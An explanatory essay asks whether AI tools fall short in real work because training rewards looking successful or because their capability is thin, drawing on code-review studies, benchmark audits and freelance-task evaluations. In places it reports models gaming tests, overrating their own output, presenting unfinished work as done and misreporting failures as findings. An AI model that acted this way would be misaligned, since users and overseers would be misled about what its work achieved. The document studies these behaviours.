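# Why generative AI tools do worse in sustained use than in demonstrations: training that rewards looking good, or thin capability

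## The gap between demonstration and use, and two explanations of it

Generative AI tools are programs that produce text, computer code, images or other material on request. Most of the ones people use for office work and programming run on a large language model, a neural network that learned its skills by predicting text. These tools often do impressive work in a demonstration or on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule) and then disappoint the people who rely on them for months. The demo-to-deployment gap is the difference between how good a tool seems in demonstrations and benchmarks and how useful it is in sustained work.

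One explanation for the gap is learned performativity, a tendency acquired in training to make output look successful whether or not it is. The term does not imply conscious intent. The other explanation is capability shortfall, which means the model cannot do the task reliably, whatever its training rewarded. Both can be true of the same tool. How much of the gap each explains matters to developers, because they fix the first by changing what training rewards and the second by building a more capable model.

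### A security scanner that newer models hardly improved

In June 2024 Dean Valentine and three friends set out to build a tool that would scan large bodies of code on its own and report security holes. They hoped it would replace much of the work of penetration testers, whom companies pay to break into their software before criminals can. Valentine recounted in *On Recent AI Model Progress* (2025) that the release of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet helped at once. When the team switched to it from OpenAI's GPT-4o, scores on their internal benchmark rose sharply towards the maximum, and the written descriptions of flaws improved.

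Then the gains mostly stopped. Laboratories kept announcing models with higher benchmark scores, and the team tried nearly every major one. One Anthropic update brought a minor improvement, the next a smaller one, and the rest nothing significant, including OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The scanner did improve over those months, but Valentine credits ordinary engineering. Most of the other startup founders Valentine spoke to, in different industries, described the same experience.

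Valentine published no figures, and a benchmark near its ceiling cannot show much further gain. But the developers' success at finding new bugs, which has no such ceiling, also stayed flat. Romero (2025), in *Even Optimists Say Recent AI Progress Feels Mostly Like Bullshit*, reports that Valentine also posted the essay on the forum LessWrong. Valentine posts there as lc and softens the claim a little in replies collected in *All of lc's Comments + Replies*, calling Claude 3.7 Sonnet better but "underwhelming". Valentine adds that the scanner's performance levelled off below a human professional's and that it made errors a professional probably would not, though the team had never hired testers for a side-by-side comparison.

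Valentine considered three reasons why scores might rise while the product did not improve. The first was that the laboratories may be cheating. They compete for investment, staff and prestige, nobody has faced a fraud case for training on test answers, and the test data for nearly every benchmark in the launch announcements was public. Valentine guessed that this explanation was "true in part but not in whole". Romero agreed with most of the essay but would not go even that far without explicit evidence, since companies also have strong reasons to avoid fraud.

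Another hypothesis is that models lack capability and the benchmarks hide this because they don't measure usefulness. A high score on an IQ puzzle gives some indication of a person's career partly because people don't train for IQ puzzles, whereas developers do build models with benchmarks in mind. Most benchmarks also resemble school exams, with self-contained problems that have short solutions. The scanner, by contrast, has to find its way around more code than the model can take in at once, work out what the application should protect and from whom, and understand the code well enough to see where that protection fails. Valentine thought the main thing models lacked was memory, since they could retain information only by writing it on a scratchpad.

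Valentine also suggested that the models are smart but "bottlenecked on alignment", meaning that they have the ability but training has aimed it at something other than what the user wants. The example came from the scanner. Security engineers at large companies get far more warnings than they can handle, so they want to hear about a flaw only if it affects live software, ideally software that an outsider can reach over the internet. The team explained this in the instructions, but the models followed them sporadically. They kept flagging code that pastes pieces of text into a database command, which is dangerous if an attacker controls one of the pieces, even where no attacker could exploit it. Valentine thinks training taught the models to "sound smart" in a live conversation, where pointing out a possible problem sounds smarter than confirming that the code looks fine. A person chatting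 with the model can ignore a false alarm, but a product that chains many model calls together passes each one on to the next step.

The example is weaker evidence than it looks. Showing that a flaw is harmless requires tracing where the text comes from, possibly through thousands of lines, and a model that cannot do this can do little except mention the flaw and hedge. The outputs did hedge, calling the problems "potential" and noting that they might not be validated. The models also disregarded circumstances the team had spelled out in full, which favours Valentine's reading, although losing track of instructions can also be a weakness of ability.

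A year later, in about March 2026, a reader of the LessWrong copy asked whether any of this still held. Someone replied "Completely different" and called the vulnerabilities "we're finding" with the latest Codex models, OpenAI's line for programming, "crazy". The wording would suit Valentine's team, but other people in the same trade had joined the thread, so it is safer to treat the reply as one practitioner's view than as Valentine's retraction. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex in early February, and *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* (Goldman, 2026) reported markedly higher scores on coding benchmarks. This time, the scores and the usefulness seem to have risen together.

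Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer program curl, also told Michigan Public (2026) that the improvement became noticeable in early 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research* cites figures from the security firm Forescout showing that, a year earlier, 55% of models had failed at basic vulnerability research and 93% had failed at developing an exploit, which is code that uses a security hole to break in. In the 2026 round, all 50 models completed the research tasks and half could generate working exploits on their own.

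The false alarms seem to have continued after the change, at least in the products people could buy. OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview*, a March 2026 announcement, describes most AI security tools as flagging low-impact findings and false positives, which security teams then spend time sorting. OpenAI was launching a competitor to those tools, so it had an incentive to criticize them. But Valentine had made the same complaint a year earlier, and OpenAI's remedy included automated validation of the model's findings.

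### How developers make a model, and what each stage rewards

The first stage is text prediction. Developers have a network predict each word, or fragment of a word, in an enormous body of text from the ones before it. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers so that the fragment that actually came next gets a higher probability in future. The result is a base model, which no grader has yet rewarded for pleasing anyone. When given a question, it may produce an answer or three more questions, since lists of questions are also a common kind of text.

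Post-training is all the training that follows text prediction. In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, Karpathy (2025) describes the order that had become standard, which was supervised tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare alternative answers to the same request and pick the one they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their picks. The language model then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

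The score in RLHF measures apparent quality, which is how good an answer looks to the grader. Actual quality is how good the answer proves when someone fully checks or uses it. The two stay close when graders can easily spot mistakes, but diverge when the grader is in a hurry, lacks expertise, or would have to run the code for a week to find the problem.

In 2025 laboratories added another major training stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether a sum is right or whether code passes its tests. Raschka's *The State Of LLMs 2025* lists RLHF as the main focus of development in 2022 and RLVR as the focus in 2025. According to Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), models trained this way learned to break problems into intermediate calculations and to go back and forth until they had worked them out. Checks on sums are hard to game, but code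 tests cover only what their writer thought of, so a model can sometimes pass them without doing the intended task. Researchers call this reward hacking.

None of these stages directly rewards what Valentine's customers wanted, which was a short list of warnings that an overworked engineer would still be glad to have a month later.

Calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A model that gives a hundred answers, each with 80% confidence, is well calibrated if about eighty are right and overconfident if fifty are. A model that knows little can still be well calibrated, provided its confidence is low where its knowledge is poor. Abstention means declining to answer or saying that one does not know. The competence boundary is the line between the tasks a model does reliably and the tasks it does not. If a model is well calibrated and abstains when it should,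 a user can see roughly where that boundary is.

Verifiability is how easily and reliably someone can check the quality of an output. It can differ sharply within one job, such as looking for security holes in software. If a model reports a hole and supplies an exploit, the report is easy to check because an attempt to break in succeeds or fails, as an article quoted by Willison (2026) points out. It is very hard to check a claim that a large program has no holes. A vague warning about a "potential" problem is somewhere between the two, since a model can generate it in a few seconds but a person may need an afternoon to dismiss it.

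### Two counterfactual questions

Learned performativity implies that the same model would do better in use if training had rewarded the real outcome, while capability shortfall implies that a more able model would do better under the same reward. If only one of these changes would help, the corresponding explanation is right. If both would help, both causes are at work, and it matters how much each contributes.

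Suppose a hypothetical tool produces 100 pieces of work, of which sixty are right, ten are visibly wrong, and thirty look right but are wrong. If a better reward led the model to flag twenty of those thirty as unfinished, the user would face ten hidden failures instead of thirty, but the tool would still get only sixty pieces right. If a more capable model trained under the old reward got twenty of the thirty right, there would also be ten hidden failures, but the tool would get eighty pieces right. Someone counting hidden failures would rate the two changes equally, even though only the second increases the amount of work the tool completes correctly.

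The two questions cannot be fully separated. Rewarding the real outcome can teach a model new skills as well as better habits, so an improvement after a change of reward does not by itself prove that the model already had the ability. Under a bad reward, a more capable model may also put some of its added ability into looking good. Valentine worried that smarter models might fix the problem or might only make it harder to detect.

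With that caution, the explanations predict different things:

| What to look at | If learned performativity dominates | If capability shortfall dominates |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Post-training makes the model sound surer than its accuracy warrants, and the base model was better calibrated | Errors cluster on rare and difficult cases, and post-training does little to the match between confidence and accuracy |
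| Self-reports | Reports lean towards success, even when evidence of failure is in front of the model | Reports go wrong where the model cannot tell that it failed, and can err either way |
| Hard-to-check work | Output looks as good as ever while actual quality drops, and a better reward recovers much of the loss | Actual quality drops because the skill is missing, and a better reward recovers little |
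| Progress over time | More able models under the same reward gain more in looks than in usefulness | The gap closes, task by task, as models become more able |

A survey of failures on hard-to-check work will not do much to settle which explanation is right, because both predict failures there. In *A Bear Case*, Ruthenis (2025) argued for thin capability, on the grounds that reinforcement learning would not generalise far beyond work that is easy to verify. Ruthenis pictured a model's competence as scattered points in the space of problems, so that it does one task superbly but fails at a very similar one that any human who managed the first could also do. (The essay's doubts about mathematics are now out of date.) The essay also contains some support for the explanation that training rewards looking good. Ruthenis suspected that an appealing personality makes a model seem smarter than it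 is, and at first found the summaries from Deep Research, an AI tool that compiles research reports, dense and intelligent, but later decided that they were mostly "slop underneath". Telling the explanations apart requires knowing whether the model could have done better, which generally takes an experiment.

Progress over time is also hard to attribute to one explanation, as the scanner's history shows. A capability shortfall predicts roughly what happened, which is that the scanner started finding bugs when newer models arrived. The flat year before that fits too, because a tool often becomes useful only once its ability passes a threshold. The programmer Willison (2026) felt that the models of November 2025 had improved incrementally until they crossed "an invisible capability line" and could solve many harder coding problems. Similarly, a scanner that is right one time in ten wastes an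 engineer's day, while one that is right nine times in ten saves it, so ability can improve for months before a customer notices. But the reward changed during the same period. RLVR had become a major part of training, and it suits bug-finding, where success and failure are clear. The newer models probably had both more ability and a better-aimed reward, and the scanner's improvement cannot show how much each contributed.

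### Other causes of the gap

Part of the gap has causes that neither explanation covers. People choose what to demonstrate. Ruthenis describes reports of AI discoveries in which scientists had picked a problem they already knew was ripe, then picked the right hypothesis from several the model generated. Test answers also leak into training data. *Against credulous AI hype*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites memorisation of a popular software benchmark, and an analysis that got full marks on several major benchmarks without solving a single task. Finally, a tool at work often lacks context that every employee has, such as which of a company's thousands of products are still running. The first two causes make a model look better in demonstrations and tests, and the third makes it do worse at work, so together they could produce a sizeable gap even for a model with decent skills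 and no habit of trying to look good.

But these factors do not explain why wrong output so often looks finished, and when a careful user removes them, some failures remain. Valentine's team chose its own tasks, used its own internal benchmark and wrote the missing context into the instructions, yet the models still called harmless code dangerous.

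## How large the gap is when real users judge the work

Valentine's account of the scanner includes no figures. Other groups have measured the gap, mostly by asking people whether they would accept work that they would have to use and that had done well on an automatic check. Much of this research is on software, because software projects already have both automated tests and maintainers who decide which changes go into the shared code.

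### Passing the tests and satisfying the maintainer

In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, published a study of agents, which are models that can read files, run commands and edit code on their own. The agents worked on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 past problems from open-source projects. For each problem, the agent gets the project as it stood before human developers fixed it and writes its own fix. A program then runs tests from the developers' solution, and the agent's score is the share of problems where its code passes.

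METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 contributions by five Anthropic and OpenAI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers accepted each contribution or requested changes, much as they would in ordinary work, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

Reviewers are inconsistent, so a rejection does not always mean that the work was bad. To measure this inconsistency, METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already merged (accepted into the shared code). The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate gets a corrected rate of 50%. The correction reduced the gap between the acceptance rate and the automatic score from 35 percentage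 points to about 24, but the maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the code that passed the tests.

The set-up was not quite real life. The maintainers overlooked missing tests in the contributions, which helped the agents, but they may also have recognised some of the human fixes, which helped the humans. The difference also varied a good deal by project, from 18 points on scikit-learn to 43 on pytest. Still, it was large everywhere, and it looks larger when converted into the length of job a model can handle. By the automatic tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an even chance on problems that take a person about 50 minutes. By the maintainers' decisions, it had an even chance on problems of about 8 minutes. (These estimates are rough, because the benchmark has few very short or very long problems.)

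There is little evidence on whether the gap was widening. Automatic scores rose about 10 points a year faster than acceptance did, but the difference was not statistically significant at the 5% level. When METR counted only models that were the best available at release, the difference fell to 4 points a year, with a very wide margin of error.

The maintainers' reasons for rejecting contributions varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more cases in which its code passed the tests without properly solving the problem. Claude 4 Opus hardly raised the share of contributions accepted, but many of a kind that would previously have failed the tests now fell short only on code quality, for example because the code was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality, where GPT-5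 was much weaker than the Anthropic models. Some contributions also fixed the problem but broke something else.

These failures affect users very differently. Wordy code that works takes up some of a reviewer's time, but the reviewer can see what is wrong with it. If code passes its tests without solving the problem, a team that relied on the tests would have shipped it without noticing the failure.

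The "half" figure describes what a maintainer gets from the agents' first attempts. Each agent had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets feedback from the reviewer and tries again. METR thinks better instructions would probably fix many of the quality problems, and it does not present the result as a limit on what the agents could do.

A smaller study, METR's *Research Update* of August 2025, looked more closely at what was missing. Its 18 tasks came from two large open-source projects and had each taken human maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours. The human solutions averaged more than 500 changed lines, compared with about 17 in the later study. An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the human-written tests, which it could not see, 38% of the time, give or take 19 percentage points. METR's researchers reviewed 15 of its contributions by hand and found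 none that a maintainer could have merged without changes.

| Problem found | Contributions that failed the tests (11) | Contributions that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests for the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems | 64% | 50% |

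Problems outside the core function, which is what the tests check, were about as common in code that passed as in code that failed. If the agent had neglected documentation because the whole task was too hard for it, we would expect less neglect in the runs where it got the logic right. METR suggests that training on automatically marked tasks may make models better at whatever a program can mark, and this pattern fits that explanation. But the evidence comes from four passing runs, and from two mature projects with very high standards.

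METR estimated that the contributions that passed needed an average of 26 more minutes of work, about a third of the time the original job had taken a person. These estimates are rough guesses by people who had not written the original code.

### Faults in the benchmarks

Some of the difference between scores and acceptance could come from mistakes in the benchmarks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports design faults and leaked test material in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer and more realistic tasks, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too.

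The audit covered 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 of them as suspicious, and OpenAI examined those in two ways. AI agents investigated them under a researcher's supervision and classed 200 as broken, or 27% of the benchmark. Experienced software engineers, with five reviewing each task, classed 249 as broken, or 34%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

Some of these faults make a model look worse than it is. Overly strict tests reject working code because it differs from the original in a detail the instructions never mentioned, and some tasks have instructions that omit a requirement or mislead the model. Weak tests make a model look better than it is by letting an incomplete fix pass, and the engineers blamed them about twice as often as the AI agents did.

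Over eight months, the best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task would score about 70%, so a model at 80% must also be passing about a third of the broken ones. Weak tests would explain some of those passes. Where the tests are too strict, the model has to match details the task doesn't specify, either by luck, by following the conventions of the surrounding code, or by remembering the original fix.

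None of this explains much of the 24-point gap in the merge study. A model that had memorized the human fix would tend to pass both the maintainers' review and the tests, so leaked answers should raise both figures. Overly strict tests would lower the automatic score and make the gap look smaller than it is. METR checked 27 problems for such tests, though not a random sample, and found only one where the tests had rejected a valid fix.

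### Whether developers work faster

Acceptance rates do not settle whether a tool is useful, because a contribution that needs half an hour of repair may still save time overall. The same organisation had tested whether AI saves time in a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025. The developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, most of which they expected to finish in an hour or two, and each task was randomly assigned to be done with or without access to AI. Willison reported that the developers afterwards estimated AI had cut their time by 20%, when it had added 19%.

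The sample was small, and METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of 2% to 39% for the slowdown. Willison suspected that the tools have a steep learning curve, in which case inexperience would explain part of the slowdown. The mistaken estimates are harder to explain that way, because these people knew their projects well and had just done the work, yet still thought the tools had sped them up. Their error is a reason to be careful with everyone's impressions of AI tools, including those of disappointed users such as Valentine.

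The slowdown finding is now out of date. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the original group, and more than 800 tasks. AI cut the time a task took by 18% for the returning developers, with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more, and by 4% for the new recruits, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals are consistent with no effect.

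METR thinks the true saving was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some of the keenest users stayed out of the study. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they did not want to do by hand. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR concluded that developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026 than a year before, but called its data very weak evidence of how much faster, and began redesigning the study.

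Later figures do not supply the missing evidence. In a survey by METR (2026), the typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI and producing between 1.4 and 2 times as much value. Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, during the months when the first trial measured a slowdown. The survey covered different people and this estimate was of value, not speed, but the trial's result is still a reason to want more than self-reports. METR's own staff, who knew the trial's results, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

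At the end of November, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) described a pilot in which each participant had eight hours to make the same program run faster. People using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 did in eight. That is a big improvement between models, but everyone in the pilot used AI, so it didn't measure the benefit over working without it. The best current reading is that AI now saves experienced developers time, but nobody has measured well how much.

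The evidence is better on where some of the savings go. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records from 718 companies to compare outcomes as firms adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding productivity rose, but the firms' software output rose by less. With agents, the delays were in code review. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. This is roughly what one would expect from the merge study when a whole company uses agents, since they speed up coding but leave colleagues with more to check and send back.

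### Paid work outside software

Most office work has no test suite. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, uses freelance projects that clients had commissioned in fields such as architecture, video, audio, graphic design and data analysis. The agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with what a paid professional delivered for the same job. The agent succeeds only if they judge its work at least as good as the professional's and acceptable to a paying client, with no partial credit.

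The best agent scored 2.5% at the start. By the time of Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%. Some of the rise came from changes the group's evaluators had made to the set-up. They provided better tools and generous budgets, and added a second agent to criticise the first one's work because agents tended to overrate what they had made. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* announced a model that scored 41.3%. The table on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists the previous version at 17.9% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 20.8%.

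An estimate of this gap is out of date within months. The index also gives little support to the idea that models fail because jobs are long. In the Center for AI Safety's results, success did not fall on projects that had taken professionals longer, and if anything it rose slightly. Agents finished in minutes some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours, but failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly.

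The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge, and this came closest to measuring apparent and actual quality side by side. The judge opened both sets of files in the proper applications and decided whether a client would accept the agent's work. The researchers adjusted its strictness until it agreed with people on four earlier models, of whose work people had accepted 3.3%. Then they applied it to two newer models:

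| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The newer models improved about sixfold according to the AI judge, but only about twofold according to human judges. One project called for images of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5's picture looked good, but it came from an image generator, and the 3D model submitted with it was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the 3D file and inspect the geometry to notice the problem, and current agents are not good at operating 3D software.

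Part of the explanation may be that newer models learn to look good faster than they learn to do the work. But if many of the newer deliverables were near misses, a slightly lenient judge would also have accepted many of them, even if none were made to look better than they were. Fable 5's design for an engagement ring was a near miss. It was far better than earlier attempts, but a close look showed problems with the prongs.

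Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, gave six models 11 tasks from its own work and marked the results by the standard it sets for employees (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two models met 65% of the requirements on average, yet Epoch would have rejected or sent back every task (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A benchmark that gave marks for each requirement would score these models at 65%, even though an employer who needs the whole job done would have only unfinished drafts, which may still help.

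In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their word limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models. The score of zero is a little harsh, because Hong and colleagues had removed a simple chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could do it acceptably most of the time. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested the next generation, and still no model met the employee standard, not even Fable 5.2, which had done so well on freelance projects.

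### Why the size does not identify the cause

The gap is large, but its measured size depends on the kind of work, the month, and whether nearly finished work gets any credit. Maintainers would have rejected about half of the test-passing code that agents wrote in 2024 and 2025. In November 2026, the best model on the freelance index still fell short on nearly six in ten projects.

Learned performativity and capability shortfall could each produce numbers like these. When an agent submitted code without proper documentation, it may have been unable to write documentation to the project's standard, or it may have been able to but didn't because its training had rewarded passing tests. A single round of feedback would help show which, because an agent that writes good documentation as soon as a reviewer asks for it already had the ability. Neither code-review study gave the agents such feedback.

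The bathroom project probably involves both causes. GPT-5.5 did not produce a usable 3D model, and it supplied a picture that made the job look done. If its training had rewarded candour, it might have handed over the same crude model with a note saying the images were unfinished. That would have been much better for the client, but the index would still have recorded the same failure.

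## How thin capability alone can produce the gap

A capability shortfall can produce a large gap even if training never rewards a model for looking good. A small error rate does far more damage in real work, which goes on for longer and resumes the next day, than in a demonstration, which is usually short and has to work only once.

### Small errors over many steps

Suppose a job takes n steps, a model gets each one right with probability p, and a single mistake spoils the result. If mistakes are independent, the chance of getting all n steps right is pⁿ. When p is 99%, the model gets a 10-step job right about 90% of the time and a 100-step job right about 37% of the time. When p is 99.9%, it gets the 100-step job right about 90% of the time.

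Someone who watched the weaker model do 10-step jobs might think it nearly ready for use. The same model would fail almost two-thirds of 100-step jobs, even though nobody had exaggerated its ability.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) solves the formula for job length. The longest job a model can finish with success rate s is about ln(s)/ln(p) steps, where p is its accuracy on a single step. For a 50% chance of finishing, the limit is 69 steps at p = 99% and 693 at p = 99.9%. On a benchmark of short questions, that tenfold improvement would appear as a gain of less than one percentage point. The arithmetic therefore implies that once a model is nearly perfect on single steps, small further gains in accuracy greatly increase the length of job it can handle, although Yann LeCun titled a slide "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed" in a 2023 talk that made similar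 assumptions.

Real jobs rarely meet the assumptions. People and models both fix mistakes, and if a model fixes half of its errors, only the other half affect the result. Errors also cluster. A model might be very good at nine jobs in ten and very bad at the tenth, yet have the same average error rate per step as a model whose errors are random. The table keeps that average at 1% before fixes and varies the other assumptions.

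| Assumption | Success over 10 steps | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, no repairs | 90% | 37% |
| Independent errors, half repaired | 95% | 61% |
| Independent errors, nine in ten repaired | 99% | 90% |
| One job in ten has nearly all the errors, no repairs | 93% | 81% |

Learning to repair nine errors in ten therefore helps as much as making a tenth as many. It also helps if errors cluster in certain kinds of job, and users can then learn which jobs to keep away from the tool, which they can't do when errors are random.

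### What happens when the steps are easy

Sinha and colleagues tested whether length alone causes failure by removing the other difficulties of a long task. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total, which required no planning or outside knowledge.

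All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step. But even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B answering without working through the problem first, reached the fifteenth turn without a mistake less than half the time. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, even though the smaller ones could also do a single step.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers edited the record of earlier turns to contain more or fewer wrong answers. The more errors a model had in its history, the more it made at turn 100, and this was true of very large models too. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a network trained to continue text will continue a pattern of mistakes as readily as any other pattern. If so, training on text prediction can cause this failure even without rewards from a grader.

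This effect cannot explain the first mistake, so it does not lower the chance of a flawless run. It matters more in ordinary work, where people can tolerate an error or two if the next fifty steps are correct.

Reasoning models did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning trained them to solve the task, or because the set-up removed their earlier reasoning from their context. Removing the history helped the other models.

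Reasoning also let models do far more steps in a single turn. Without it, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could not add more than six numbers per turn at 80% accuracy. With it, GPT-5 added 2,176 numbers and Claude Sonnet 4 added 432. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about one uncorrected mistake in 10,000 steps. A sum is an easy test, though, because a model can add the numbers in any order, whereas a programmer who misunderstands a file in the first hour may build on the mistake all day.

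### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

The same multiplication applies to a short task that someone repeats. If an agent succeeds on 70% of attempts and the attempts are independent, it has a 99.8% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries and a 17% chance of succeeding all five times. Researchers call the first measure pass@k and the second pass^k, where k is the number of attempts. Pass@k is the relevant measure for a recorded demonstration, because whoever records it can keep the best take, but a company that lets an agent issue refunds needs a measure much closer to pass^k.

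The two measures can also be equal. If the agent always solves seven tasks in ten and never solves the other three, both are 70%. Actual agents are somewhere in between. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of METR's data in which the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Much of the failure is therefore due to particular tasks, but a good deal is still due to chance.

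Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton measured this in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) for 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, the newest including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that involve web browsing and handling files, and 26 tasks from τ-bench, a simulated airline service desk where an agent can change bookings and issue refunds. Each agent tried each task five times. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail and changed data formats.

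Accuracy rose a lot over those 24 months, but an overall reliability score rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on the service desk and barely at all on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again. Most handled broken tools well, but some did worse when a request was reworded, such as "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". Customers may therefore get worse results than a presenter who has already found wording that works.

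The consistency part of that score can fall as an agent improves. For a task that an agent solves in a share q of its runs, the score for consistent outcomes is (2q − 1)². An agent that always fails scores a perfect 1, while a successor that solves the task four times in five scores only 0.36, although any user would prefer the successor. Consistency can therefore stay flat while pass^k really improves. This scoring may also help explain why smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, though Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to attempt a task.

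This objection does not undermine the evidence of variation. The researchers turned off random sampling wherever the model allowed it, and agents still gave different results on identical tasks. An agent that solves a task four times in five has only about a one-in-three chance of solving it five times in a row.

### Do agents have a half-life?

METR summarises an agent's ability by its time horizon, the length of task it has an even chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a person. The philosopher Toby Ord noticed that METR's results resembled radioactive decay. He proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that each agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person. Doubling a task's length would then square the chance of success, so an agent that completes a one-day task half the time would complete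 a two-day task a quarter of the time.

By Ord's formula, an agent can complete tasks about a third as long as its 50% time horizon with 80% reliability, and about one-seventieth as long with 99% reliability. In METR's tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, which is a little shorter than the formula predicts. The formula puts its 99% horizon at under one minute. The same AI could therefore complete an hour-long task in a demonstration but be dependable only on tasks of about a minute.

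Ord took the pattern as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts, that failing any part fails the whole task, and that agents are poor at recovering from mistakes. People seemed to do better on long tasks. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would then imply about 6% success at 12 hours, but people still succeeded more than 20% of the time. They may have been fixing their errors, or the average may have combined people of very different skill.

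In February 2026 Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Another researcher had fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data, with a shape parameter that equals 1 if the failure rate is constant and is smaller if the rate falls as the task proceeds. The estimates clustered around 0.6 for AI agents and came to 0.37 for people. For a given time horizon, a lower value means more success on very long tasks but less on short ones. At 0.6, the 99% horizon is roughly 1/1,200 of the 50% horizon. METR's own curve fits the data slightly better and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times longer, so Ord now calls such estimates "deeply uncertain".

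Zhao showed that even the direction of the change does not follow from these curves. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and the failure rate within each is constant. The successes on long tasks will come mostly from the easy half, so the average failure rate will seem to fall with length even though no agent became more dependable along the way. (Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.)

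Repeated runs give a better test. If the failure rate is constant, four runs of one task carry the same total risk as one run of a task four times as long, whatever the mix of easy and hard tasks. Requiring all four runs to succeed should therefore cut the time horizon to a quarter. In an analysis of METR's data that Zhao cites, the horizon shrank by a factor of only 2.3 to 2.4, which suggests that doubling a task's length more than doubles the risk. This inference depends on several assumptions, including that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. It also doesn't show whether agents deteriorate as they work or whether long tasks are harder from the start because of their length.

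Zhao then ran an experiment that could separate them. The open model Qwen3-8B attempted 100 problems, each a chain of small calculations, eight times with 24 steps and eight times with 48. The first 24 steps were the same in both versions. The model got all 24 right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version, but in only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop at greater lengths. The long version's instructions contained longer lists of numbers, which added only 144 tokens (the word fragments that models read) but accounted for most of Qwen3-8B's drop. Longer lists accounted for about half of gpt-oss-20b's drop.

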